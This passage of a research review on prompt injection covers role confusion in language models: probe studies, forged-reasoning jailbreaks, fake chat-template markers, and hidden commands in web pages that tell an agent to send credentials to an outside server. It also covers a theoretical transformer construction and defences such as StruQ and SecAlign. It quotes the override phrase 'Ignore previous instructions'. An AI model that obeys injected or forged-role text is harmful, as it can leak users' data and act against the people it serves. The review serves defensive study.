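| Correct | 85 | 74 | 96 |
| None | 83 | 75 | 92 |
| All inside user markers | 85 | 82 | 92 |

Removing the markers hardly changed the scores. The reasoning text inside the user message scored only 2% as user text, although its true role was now user.

A single chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations on each of four open models, this time wrapping all the text in tool markers. This setup resembles an indirect injection. User-style text still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output. Assistant-style text scored between 85% and 98% as assistant text.

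The genuine markers had some effect. On gpt-oss-20b, moving user text into a tool result lowered the text's Userness from 99.7% to 87.6% and raised its score as tool output from 0.0% to 9.3%. The test put whole conversations inside the tool result, so the messages around each user message suggested a real chat. A single fake request in the middle of a web page has less surrounding text that suggests one.

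Ye and colleagues concluded that style dominates role markers, and that being marked as reasoning and sounding like reasoning produce the same internal signal.

### From misattribution to attack success

To test whether this signal affects behaviour, the researchers wrote forged reasoning that argued for answering a harmful request and added it to the user's message. Six OpenAI models complied with 0 to 4% of the requests without the forgery and about 60% with it. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded almost as often (60%) as plausible ones (63%).

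Style mattered much more. When another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept the argument, their success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probe's average CoTness reading on gpt-oss-20b also fell, from 79% for the original forgeries to 29% for the rewritten ones. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%, less than the original forgeries.

The researchers also removed one feature of the style at a time. Rewriting the clipped fragments as full sentences reduced the success rate from 61% to 26%, replacing just the phrase "The user" reduced it to 42%, and changing "we" and "us" only reduced it to 58%. These figures are supposed to be for gpt-oss-20b alone, but that model's success rate in the main experiment was above 80%, so the 61% baseline may be an average over all six models.

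Some cues are as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and gets a different token id from "The" in the middle of a sentence. The token without the space strongly raised CoTness, and the token with the space did not.

A second experiment tested ordinary injections against an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise web pages in which the researchers had hidden a command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. They varied only the text around the command, using 212 wrappers. Some attributed the command to an author in plain words, some copied or altered headers from chat templates, and some contained no hint of a role.

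In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Wrappers that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the wrappers but all of the top 5% by Userness. In a regression that controlled for the role each wrapper named, each additional ten points of Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

The highest-scoring wrappers weaken the idea that style is the main cue. The command was the same in every wrapper, so its style could not explain the differences in score. The top five wrappers all imitated chat headers, and none was a plain sentence about authorship. One contained the text of gpt-oss's own reserved markers, which the model would have received as real control tokens if the tokenizer parsed markers in tool output.

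### The "Who Said What" test

Edelman and colleagues designed a test that separates misleading content from fake structure. They give a model a conversation, pick a snippet that occurs only once, and ask whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. They compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer.

To create misleading content, researchers take real agent conversations and paste the text of several consecutive messages into one message, without any markers between them. They then ask about a passage from the middle. For example, a tool result might contain a user's question and the assistant's answer. The genuine markers identify all of it as tool output, but it reads like an exchange between a user and the assistant.

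In a test of fake structure, researchers fill every message with random web text, so the content gives no clue to the sender. They then put imitation markers, written in ordinary tokens, around part of a message. They try several styles of imitation on each model and report the most effective.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by misleading content but failed on fake structure. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. Qwen3.5-27B answered every question about unmodified conversations correctly but got every question involving misleading content or fake structure wrong.

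Gemini 3.6 Flash usually followed the genuine markers when only the content was misleading, and imitation markers misled it when the content gave no indication of role. Its behavior therefore doesn't fit a general rule that style dominates. Content and markers also seem to be partly separate cues in Qwen3.5-27B, because fine-tuning it against one kind of deception gave little or no protection against the other.

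Part of the disagreement is about what "style" means. Ye and colleagues note that their argument extends to other cues an attacker controls, including position and plain statements of authorship. In that broad sense, style includes imitation markers, and the "Who Said What" results support Ye and colleagues. But a developer who took "style" to mean only tone and wording would protect GPT-5.4 better than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

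The two groups also used different methods. One read the activations of open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, while Edelman and colleagues asked mostly closed models a question. Edelman and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they word the question, and they do not claim that a model always uses the same mixture of cues. The contrast between Gemini and GPT-5.4 in this test may therefore not hold when the models work as agents.

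Zhan and colleagues found in three model families that genuine markers can also have a large effect when the wording stays the same. The markers' weak effect in the probe experiments may be specific to the models tested, or to text with a very recognisable style.

### Task type and closeness to the start

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied which cues a model learns when it is fine-tuned to separate roles. They suspected that a model could score well on prompt injection tests by recognising typical attacks, without attending to roles.

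Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. In each test, the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and the user made one. The researchers then added a sentence to either the user's message or the system message, telling the model to ignore the restriction. A model that tracks roles should refuse when the sentence is in the user's message, but has good reason to comply when it is in the system message, which is allowed to change its own rules. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, so fine-tuning had made it less sensitive to the role.

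For their main experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system message contained a task, and the user's message could be read either as material for that task or as a new instruction. The correct response always treated it as material. The researchers then tested the model with attacks on a system message that guarded a password. The training data contained no attacks, so the model could not have memorised them.

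The trained model resisted many attacks, but it failed when the user asked it to check the grammar of the phrase "Access Granted". It returned the phrase, which was also the reply reserved for people with the password. The system messages used in training had included similar language tasks, so the model seemed to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appeared. When the researchers tested this by swapping the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data, the model's replies stayed largely the same.

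They then added swapped examples to the training data. Resistance rose from 33% to 96% on a set of attacks that try to extract the system message, and from 33% to 72% on a set that tries to force access.

The improved model had learned another shortcut. It became much easier to attack when the researchers put general advice, such as an instruction to be truthful, before the password task in the system message. Its accuracy on one simple attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same advice after the task did less harm.

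The added advice changed both the meaning of the prompt and the position of the task, so the researchers tested position alone in two ways. They inserted meaningless tokens before the task, and they changed the position numbers the model receives with each token, which makes text seem further from the start without adding tokens. In both tests, the model followed the password task less reliably as the distance grew. It apparently gave the first few tokens special authority and treated all later tokens, including the user's message, about equally.

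The genuine role markers were in the prompt throughout. Wang and colleagues suggest that these markers are a weak signal because few appear during pretraining, while the model already has strong mechanisms for recognising the start of a text. Training the markers' vectors changed resistance to the four sets of attacks on Llama by −1 to 3 points. Widening the gap in position numbers between the two roles increased resistance more.

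These were small models from 2024, fine-tuned on little data, and current models have had far more training on roles. But Ye and colleagues used probes and found a similar bias toward early text in gpt-oss-20b. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system message 100 tokens in. That message scored only about 5% as system text, while unmarked text near the start scored close to 100%. Position is normally an excellent cue because the system message comes first.

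### Which instruction wins

A model's choice between two instructions is hard to explain because position, role and wording usually change together. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed only how it was delivered. In each of their 1,080 scenarios, no reply can satisfy all the instructions. In one, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different way to write field names, and Qwen3-8B used the one in the tool result.

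The researchers scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. They ran most of the models both with and without reasoning, which gave 26 combinations of model and setting.

The models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. The wording and role were the same in both cases, so the message boundary must have caused the difference. In these tests the models were sensitive to message boundaries, even if they did not use the roles correctly.

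In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to write a file, the researchers sent an operator's policy first, either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or in a user message with the same label. In all 26 combinations, the models followed the policy less often when it was in its proper role than when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 points. They may still have identified its source correctly but given it too little weight.

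Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, also compared conflicts across roles with conflicts inside a single message. They used 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. Their measure is

system authority delta = system instruction's success across roles − first instruction's success inside one user message

A positive number should mean that the system role adds authority. All eight models could satisfy the requirements more than 94% of the time when nothing conflicted.

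| Model | System authority delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Two Llama models | −0.26 and −0.29 |

The result for Gemma-3-27B is a useful check because the model's template has no separate system role. The template puts the system text in the user's message, so the delta should be close to zero.

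The negative results are harder to interpret because the comparison changes both the message boundary and the role. Laddha and colleagues found that an instruction loses much of the advantage of coming first when the conflicting instruction is in a separate message. If this is also true of the Llama models, the delta could be negative even without a bias against the system role. The positive results are more convincing because they appeared despite that loss.

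The two studies still differ on gpt-oss-20b. The system role helped in the study that used formatting requirements, while the developer role hurt in the one that used tool and file choices, so whether a role adds authority probably depends on the task.

Claims of authority in a message's text can outweigh the message's role. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Control Illusion* that separating system and user messages did not reliably establish priority among instructions in six models, even when the conflicts were over simple formatting. Attributing a requirement to a chief executive within a single user message influenced the models more than the system role did.

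### What a probe shows about a model's beliefs

A Userness score is the probability that the probe, a classifier, assigns to the user role. The probabilities across all roles must add up to 100%, and the probe has no category for cases where the model has not settled on a role. A score of 85% therefore does not mean that the model is 85% confident that the user wrote the text.

Probe accuracy also needs a suitable baseline. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict, before the model began its reply, whether it would follow the system or the user. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, was 97%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a classifier given only the type of conflict, the phrasing styles and which instruction was in which role reached 80%. The activations therefore added 17 points, rather than the 47 that a comparison with guessing would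 suggest.

An accurate probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use. The researchers tested this by steering, or adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model generates text. If a probe has found the signal that determines how the conflict is resolved, adding its vector should change the outcome.

On four types of conflict, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in 13.2% of coherent replies without steering. Steering with the average of four probes, one for each type, raised this to 53.0%. Another vector separated the two outcomes better than any other vector tested, but steering with it raised the rate to only 15.6%. Three common ways of fitting a probe also produced vectors that pointed in very different directions, although all of them predicted the outcome well. A probe's accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether its vector can change the model's behavior.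 Balp-Straffon and colleagues report that the vectors Zeng (2025) built from social cues in *Who is In Charge?* also failed to reliably change which instruction the model followed.

Ye and colleagues changed the injected text and measured both the probe's Userness score and the attack's success. The score predicted success, and changing the text's style changed both. These results leave open whether the signal the probe measures causes the model to comply, because a wrapper could raise Userness and separately make the command more persuasive. Steering a model along the user direction while keeping the text fixed would test this more directly.

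The same probes predicted the outcomes of ordinary conflicts less well. On 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, predictions based on the probes had an AUC of 0.74, meaning that they had a 74% chance of ranking a random case in which the user's instruction won above a random case in which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and predictions based only on the number of tokens scored 0.59.

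Researchers can also measure attribution by asking the model who sent a passage, but an injection can change the model's answer and still control its behaviour. When Edelman and colleagues asked two open models this question, the models misattributed parts of a tool result exactly when an injection had fooled them. The researchers then added a line to the injection telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. The attack still worked, but Gemma 4 31B gave the wrong source almost 0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 25% of the time. A probe on the models' activations still flagged every injection.

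Edelman and colleagues trained that probe on whole artificial conversations. They described probes trained on single messages, as in the tomato experiment, as an "inconsistent interpretability tool". The examples used to train a probe can affect what it appears to show about a model's beliefs.

The strongest claim in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* is that genuine role boundaries do not survive in the model's activations. However, the probes were trained on neutral text, where no stylistic cue competed with the role markers. They may have detected a signal for how text of a given role should sound, while the model encoded the true role elsewhere in the activations. Researchers could test this by training a probe to identify the true role in passages whose style and markers conflict. If the probe worked on new conversations, the information would be present in the model, and the failure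 would be in how the model uses it.

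## Why training can miss the correct rule

If the encoding guarantee holds, a model can identify every role by finding the latest reserved start marker and reading the role name after it. Frontier models still accept forged user messages. Edelman and colleagues propose that this happens because ordinary training conversations fit several rules equally well, including rules that an attacker can exploit.

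To make the argument exact, they designed a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and chose its weights by hand. It follows the correct rule or one of two wrong ones, depending on a few settings.

### Two layers with one attention head each

In a transformer, each token collects information from itself and earlier tokens through attention heads. A head gives every available token a score, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the values stored at those tokens. The conversion is exponential, so a token with a clearly higher score than the others gets nearly all the weight.

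The word "user" names a role only when it comes directly after a start marker, so the model needs two steps to find the role. One layer records, at each token, what comes before it. A second layer can then look for a role word that directly follows a start marker.

Induction heads work in the same two stages. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines their task as predicting B when the current symbol is A and B came after the previous A. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do this. The proof covers only the standard task, so it does not rule out a small one-layer model that tracks roles.

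In the simplified setting, every message has a reserved start marker, a role (USER, TOOL or MODEL), a colon, content and a reserved end marker. Each model message follows a user or tool message. While writing its reply, the transformer must identify whether the user or a tool sent the previous message. It does this with a score z, which is positive for the user and negative for a tool.

In the first layer, token j gives an earlier token k the score

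−λ(j − k − 1)²

This is highest for the token just before j, and a large λ puts almost all the weight there. Each token stores how much of its attention went to a reserved start (s_real), how much went to a fake one (s_fake), and an average content score (C).

In the second layer, the score of token j is

κj + γ·start_j + β(n_j + s_real + η·s_fake)

The κ term favours later tokens. The β term favours the role words USER and TOOL when they follow a start marker, with n_j equal to 1 for these words and 0 for everything else, including MODEL. The γ term favours reserved start markers, for which start_j is 1, and matters only for a rule based on content. The parameter η sets how much a fake start counts relative to a reserved one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally).

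The head then computes z as the weighted average of

(1 − w)C_j + w·r_j

where r_j is +1 at USER, −1 at TOOL and 0 elsewhere. With w = 1, the content has no influence. The whole computation needs only twelve numbers per token.

### A fake marker in both layers

Suppose a tool returns the word "sunny", followed by a forged user message containing the word "pay". The model is about to begin its reply.

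| Position | Token |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | start, TOOL, colon, "sunny" |
| 5–9 | fake end, fake start, USER, colon, "pay" |
| 10 | end |
| 11–13 | start, MODEL, colon |

In the first layer, TOOL records that a reserved start came before it, and so does MODEL. USER records a fake start. If the maximum length is 20 tokens, the construction sets β to 40κ, which gives these scores in the second layer:

| Token | Formula | Score with η = 0 | Score with η = 1 |
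|---|---|---|---|
| TOOL (position 2) | 2β + 2κ | 82κ | 82κ |
| USER (position 7) | (1 + η)β + 7κ | 47κ | 87κ |
| MODEL (position 12) | β + 12κ | 52κ | 52κ |

Every other token scores 41κ or less. When η is 0, TOOL scores highest by a wide margin, z is close to −1, and the model correctly attributes the message to a tool. When η is 1, both role words follow a start that counts fully, so the later one scores higher, z is close to +1, and the model attributes the message to the user.

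MODEL also follows a reserved start token, but the second layer doesn't select it because its n is 0. Without the n term, the layer would select MODEL, the header of the model's own reply.

In this example, the answer changes only when η passes 0.875. A model can therefore give fake starts considerable weight and still answer correctly, at least when the forged header comes only a few tokens after the real one.

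### What the construction guarantees

Edelman and colleagues' Theorem A.1 turns the example into a guarantee. Let T be the maximum length of a conversation in tokens, including any injected text. Set w = 1, γ = 0 and

λ ≥ log(8T²), κ > 2 log(4T), β = 2κT

Then, for every conversation of at most T tokens and at every point in each reply:

- with η = 0, the model predicts the true role of the preceding message, whatever the attacker injected;
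- with η = 1, the model predicts the latest USER or TOOL that follows a start of either kind.

In both cases y·z > ½, where y is +1 if the predicted role is the user and −1 if it is a tool.

The proof starts with a first layer that works perfectly. In the second layer, the correct role word's attention score then exceeds every other token's by at least κ. The first layer's actual errors are small and reduce this margin by at most half. The remaining margin leaves less than a quarter of the attention for all other tokens combined. Their values lie between −1 and 1, so z has the correct sign and a magnitude of more than ½.

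The theorem assumes that reserved markers cannot occur inside content, that an injection leaves the genuine boundaries in place, and that the model's own replies contain no markers of either kind. A server that turns copied markers into reserved ids breaks the first assumption. The length limit matters because β grows with T, so that a role word near the beginning can outscore everything after it.

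The construction also makes the task easier by assuming that the model stores reserved and fake starts as entirely separate features, so it can ignore one without affecting the other. On Llama-3.1, Zhan and colleagues found that the vector of the nearest ordinary token had the full effect of the reserved marker. The two may therefore be harder to separate in a trained model.

The theorem shows that a transformer can separate roles reliably if the encoding guarantee holds, although training may not lead it to do so. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that any separation a model infers from content is forgeable, because the attacker can also write the content that the model uses to decide. This is true of rules based on style or on text that looks like a marker, but when η = 0, the decision depends on ids that the attacker cannot produce.

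### Why clean conversations cannot teach the difference

The same transformer can also ignore structure and judge the sender from the content. Each word x has the score

ℓ(x) = log(D_u(x) / D_t(x))

where D_u(x) and D_t(x) are its frequencies in user messages and tool messages. If "please" is four times as common in user messages, its score is log 4, or about 1.39. A word four times as common in tool output scores −1.39. The first layer averages these scores near the end of the previous message, and the second layer retrieves the average. This rule is right only with high probability, since a user can happen to write something that resembles tool output.

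Three kinds of attack can distinguish between the rules a model might have learned. A content-only injection puts user-like words in a tool message. A structure-only injection adds a fake user header but keeps tool-like words. A full injection uses both the fake header and user-like words.

| Rule | Clean conversation | Content-only | Structure-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
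| Read the role after any start (η = 1) | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Read the role after a reserved start (η = 0) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The entries for the content rule hold with high probability when the user and tool vocabularies differ enough. The other entries always hold under the theorem's assumptions.

On clean conversations, all three rules give the same answer. The two structural rules also produce identical hidden states (the vectors inside the network) and identical scores. In the formula for the second layer, η appears only as a multiplier of s_fake, which is zero at every token when there is no fake start, so every value of η gives the same result.

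Training adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the model's prediction error. If changing η does not change the error, the data does not push it in either direction. More clean conversations would not help, and a test on clean conversations would not reveal the problem, because a model that treats fake markers as real would still get a perfect score.

Content-only attacks do not solve this problem. Training on them penalises the content rule, because it gives the wrong answer, but they contain no fake starts either, so the value of η still makes no difference.

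*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can behave very differently in use. Prompt injection is likely to expose the difference, because attackers look for inputs on which a wrong rule fails.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* compares a model that relies on style to someone who guesses a stranger's profession from their clothes instead of checking their ID. A model that relies on copied markers makes a similar mistake, like someone who checks the ID but accepts a photocopy.

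A real model can combine rules. In the construction, any w between 0 and 1 mixes content with structure, and the output still matches the structural answer if w is large enough. For example, if no word scores beyond ±1.39, w must be above about 0.73. Some reliance on style is therefore harmless, provided the structural part of the rule is correct.

### The toy training run

Edelman and colleagues then trained small two-layer transformers from scratch to find out which rule they would learn. The conversations consisted of random tokens, drawn from one distribution for user messages and another for tool messages. The model's replies came from a third distribution after a user message and a fourth after a tool message, so a model had to track roles to predict its replies well.

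Training had three stages, which imitated the training of a real chat model:

1. **Pretraining, 500 steps.** In 90% of the conversations, nothing marked where a message began or who had sent it. The other 10% had role names and separators made from ordinary tokens.
2. **Instruction tuning, 200 steps.** All conversations were clean and had reserved markers.
3. **Training against content-based attacks, 400 steps.** In half of the conversations, some tool messages contained user-like tokens or some user messages contained tool-like ones. The correct replies still followed the true roles.

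The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model's predictions were closer to the right reply distribution than to the wrong one. They repeated the training from 64 random starting points.

| Input | After instruction tuning | After training against content-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Almost always correct | Mostly correct |
| Content-only injection | Mostly wrong | Mostly correct |
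| Structure-only injection | Almost always correct | Mostly wrong |
| Full injection | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong, but slightly less often |

The results after instruction tuning match the content rule, and the results at the end of training match the rule that accepts any start. The attention patterns are consistent with this. The models first attended almost entirely to nearby content, and later to the latest role name that seemed to begin a message, whether the start before it was reserved or fake. Three-layer models gave similar results.

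After instruction tuning, the models resisted fake markers only because markers of any kind had little effect on them. That resistance disappeared once later training made structure useful. A developer who tested structure-only attacks at the earlier stage could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the models could distinguish fake markers from real ones.

Pretraining probably explains why content came first. Content was informative in every conversation, while separators appeared in only a tenth of them. Those separators that were made from ordinary tokens were accurate, which gave the models some basis for relying on them. The researchers used the same tokens as fake markers in the attacks, and neither later stage contained an example in which these tokens were misleading.

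Image models show a similar effect of early training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), models often came to rely on texture when it was highly predictive early in training. They did better on images with conflicting cues when texture had been visible but less predictive. Later fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut worked could quickly undo this benefit.

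Earlier research also found models moving from one wrong cue to another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed that reducing an image model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with roles. Their model no longer relied on the type of task, but relied instead on closeness to the start of the text.

The toy setting is much simpler than real conversation. Its tokens have no meaning or order within a message, and a fake start is always the same single token. In a real model, a copied marker is usually several ordinary tokens, and an attacker can vary it.

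### The check on Qwen3.5-27B

Edelman and colleagues next tested whether training a full-sized model to resist one kind of deception would also protect it against the other. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-27B on their "Who Said What" task, where the original model had failed every question about either kind. One version trained on three forms of misleading content without markers, and the other on four forms of fake marker. The training data was otherwise the same.

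The final test used new tasks, a reworded question and only injections that neither version had trained on. One injection imitated Qwen's native chat template. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
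| Fake markers in Qwen's native format | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Fake markers in six other formats | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Training against misleading content gave partial protection against some unfamiliar markers but none against the native format, the obvious one for an attacker to copy. Training against fake markers gave no protection against misleading content.

The check on Qwen3.5-27B supports the toy result only in part. In the toy models, training against content-based attacks made structure-based attacks more effective. Qwen3.5-27B already failed every question about fake markers, so it could not get worse, and it improved on six formats. The check shows that protection hardly transfers between the two kinds of attack, but it cannot show that fixing one weakness creates another.

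The fine-tuning also taught the model only to answer a question about who had sent a passage. Edelman and colleagues did not report whether either version became harder to hijack when working as an agent.

### Whether broader training data would be enough

Edelman and colleagues do not prove that training must produce a wrong rule. They chose the weights in their construction by hand and state that they "do not prove that gradient descent selects these weights" (gradient descent is the standard training method). They offer the construction to illustrate how such rules could work, and do not claim to have identified the circuit that the toy models learned.

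The experiments also do not show that broader data would fail. In the construction, a conversation with a misleading fake start and the correct answer is enough to penalise a high η, but no stage of the toy training included one. The fake starts in pretraining always marked real message boundaries. The Qwen version trained on four kinds of fake marker handled seven new kinds perfectly, including the native format. The obvious next test, which the researchers do not report, is to train one model on both kinds of attack and then try full injections in unfamiliar formats.

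In Zhan and colleagues' comparison with base models, ordinary chat training strengthened each model's preference for reserved markers over split ones, which suggests that it already teaches part of the distinction between genuine markers and copies. But a model with this preference can still accept a copy when the copy is the latest marker in the conversation.

Some evidence suggests that training against a wider range of attacks helps. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model against attacks that another model generated throughout training. The trained model also became more resistant to attacks outside its training set, including one that inserts a fake system message. This improvement could have come from learning to check for reserved markers or from getting better at recognising suspicious text.

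Edelman and colleagues concede that the kind of spoofing they studied "may be entirely solved in future models" by adding examples of it to the training data. They still consider this solution brittle, because a model can learn to handle all the added examples without learning the rule behind them.

Models may already have learned the wrong rule for forged reasoning. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, most leading closed models now resist attacks in which a user's message imitates the model's own reasoning. They seem to do so by rejecting reasoning that sounds unlike their own, not by identifying which role the text came from. If so, a better imitation could still succeed, and a model might reject genuine reasoning because it sounds unfamiliar.

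## Training models to respect reserved delimiters

Ordinary conversations don't teach a model to ignore copied markers, but developers can write training examples that do. Overlapping groups of researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta tried this with StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. All three methods separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, which is simpler than ranking four or five roles. OpenAI has trained its models to follow the full ranking.

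### StruQ

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines a front end, which prepares the model's input, with a model trained to read the front end's format. The front end receives the instruction and the data separately from an application and puts them in a template with headings for the instruction, the data and the response. In the common template that StruQ adapts, each heading consists of three hash marks, a word and a colon. StruQ replaces these parts with five reserved tokens: one for the hash marks, one for each of the three words, and one for the colon.

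Before filling the template, the front end deletes the text of any reserved token from the data. It also deletes pairs of hash marks, because Chen and colleagues found that a heading forged with them was somewhat effective as an attack. It repeats the scan until nothing changes.

The five tokens are new to the model, so they have no learned vectors. Chen and colleagues initialized each one with the vector of the ordinary token it replaced, and training then moved the new vectors away from the originals. Fine-tuning alone was not enough for the model to learn a useful vector from scratch.

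They then fine-tuned a base model on three kinds of example:

- Half are ordinary examples with no injection.
- In a quarter, the data ends with an instruction from another example. The real instruction might be to write a Python function for the task in the data, which is to check whether a number is prime. The data then also asks whether dinosaurs exist. The correct response is still just the function.
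- In the remaining quarter, the data also contains fake delimiters and a made-up response, so the real task looks finished before the injected instruction begins.

Examples without a data part stay unchanged. The injected instructions come from the same dataset as the genuine ones, so the model cannot learn to recognise them by their wording. Chen and colleagues suspect this is one reason StruQ did better than BIPIA, a similar defence whose injected instructions come from a different source. In StruQ's tests, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions still worked against BIPIA in 54% of cases.

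The tests used 208 examples, and the data in each ended with an injected instruction to print the word "Hacked!". The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Attack | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Fake response with the real delimiters | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
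| Injection written and revised by another language model | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Token search using the model's weights (GCG) | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

The defence had little effect on answer quality. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older model. The share of comparisons in which it preferred the newer model's answer (the win rate) rose from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

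Chen and colleagues tested StruQ against look-alikes made of ordinary tokens, using nine variations on the usual headings, such as a missing colon, different capitals or a typing error. Eight of them worked at least 85% of the time on the undefended models, but none worked more than 1% of the time after training. The tests never included exact copies of the reserved markers split into ordinary tokens, because the filter deletes those copies. A server that encodes markers as ordinary text instead of deleting them would give the model this untested input.

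The reserved tokens made no measurable difference to security in these tests. With the filter and training in place, each type of attack using copied or altered delimiters succeeded at most 1% of the time, whether the real delimiters were reserved tokens or ordinary text. The reserved version had a slightly higher win rate, 67.6% against 66.0%. Chen and colleagues still recommend reserved tokens because they may help against attacks nobody has tried yet.

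They also tried to teach the model more directly which delimiters to trust, by replacing all the genuine delimiters in some examples with fake ones and training it to reject those inputs. Used alone, this training made the model reject some clean inputs, and the strongest of six simple attacks succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 41% without any defence. The experiment used text delimiters, so reserved ones might have given a different result. The examples also never contained genuine and fake delimiters together, as an attacker's input would.

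StruQ's final training mix does contain such cases. In the toy transformer of Edelman and colleagues, examples like these would penalise the rule that accepts any start marker. But they also fit the simpler rule of answering the first instruction and ignoring any later ones. The format has only one instruction and one piece of data, so a genuine second request never follows the data, and the model never has to distinguish one from a forgery.

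### SecAlign

StruQ trains the model only on correct responses. Because a language model can write an enormous number of responses, making the correct one more likely may do little to suppress the one the attacker wants. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

For the example about prime numbers, the better response y_w is the Python function, and the worse response y_l is an answer about dinosaurs. These pairs can be generated automatically, because the worse response is the correct response to the example that the injection came from. In 90% of the pairs, the injected instruction is added directly to the data. The other 10% also have fake delimiters and a fake response.

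The loss for an input x is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the model before this training, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is 0.1. This form of preference optimisation is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

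At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training lowers the log probability of the worse response by 20 and leaves the better one's unchanged, the bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to about 0.13. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the worse responses fell to about −140 with StruQ and about −300 with SecAlign.

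Simple injections no longer worked on any of the five models. The table shows the highest success rate among three automated searches for effective injections and the win rate without an attack, both as percentages.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, StruQ | Attack success, SecAlign | Win rate, undefended | Win rate, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89 | 27 | 1 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
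| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97 | 45 | 8 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Llama-7B | 97 | 60 | 14 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 41 | 1 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 98 | 43 | 9 | 69.5 | 68.9 |

Performance fell slightly on other measures. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 2 to 3 points for the two models tested.

The loss scores only responses, so it rewards any rule that selects the right one, whether or not the rule uses the delimiters. In the format Chen and colleagues used for Mistral-7B-Instruct, only a space separates the instruction from the data, yet the strongest attack succeeded just 1% of the time. This suggests that reserved delimiters were not essential. The model must have used something else, perhaps the order of the instructions.

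SecAlign's tests included forged turns whose fake delimiters differed from those in training. But *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign, like StruQ, filters special tokens out of the data. Its results therefore don't cover cases where a marker's exact text is split into ordinary tokens either.

### Meta-SecAlign

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports that applying SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B reduced the share of agentic tasks it completed in AgentDojo from 59.8% to 6.2%. The attack success rate fell to zero, but this is weak evidence of security because the model completed so few tasks.

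They traced much of the damage to the position of the injections. SecAlign had always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in the input. In AgentDojo, the system message contains several instructions and the user's request comes after them. When a user asked the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, the agent returned an empty reply.

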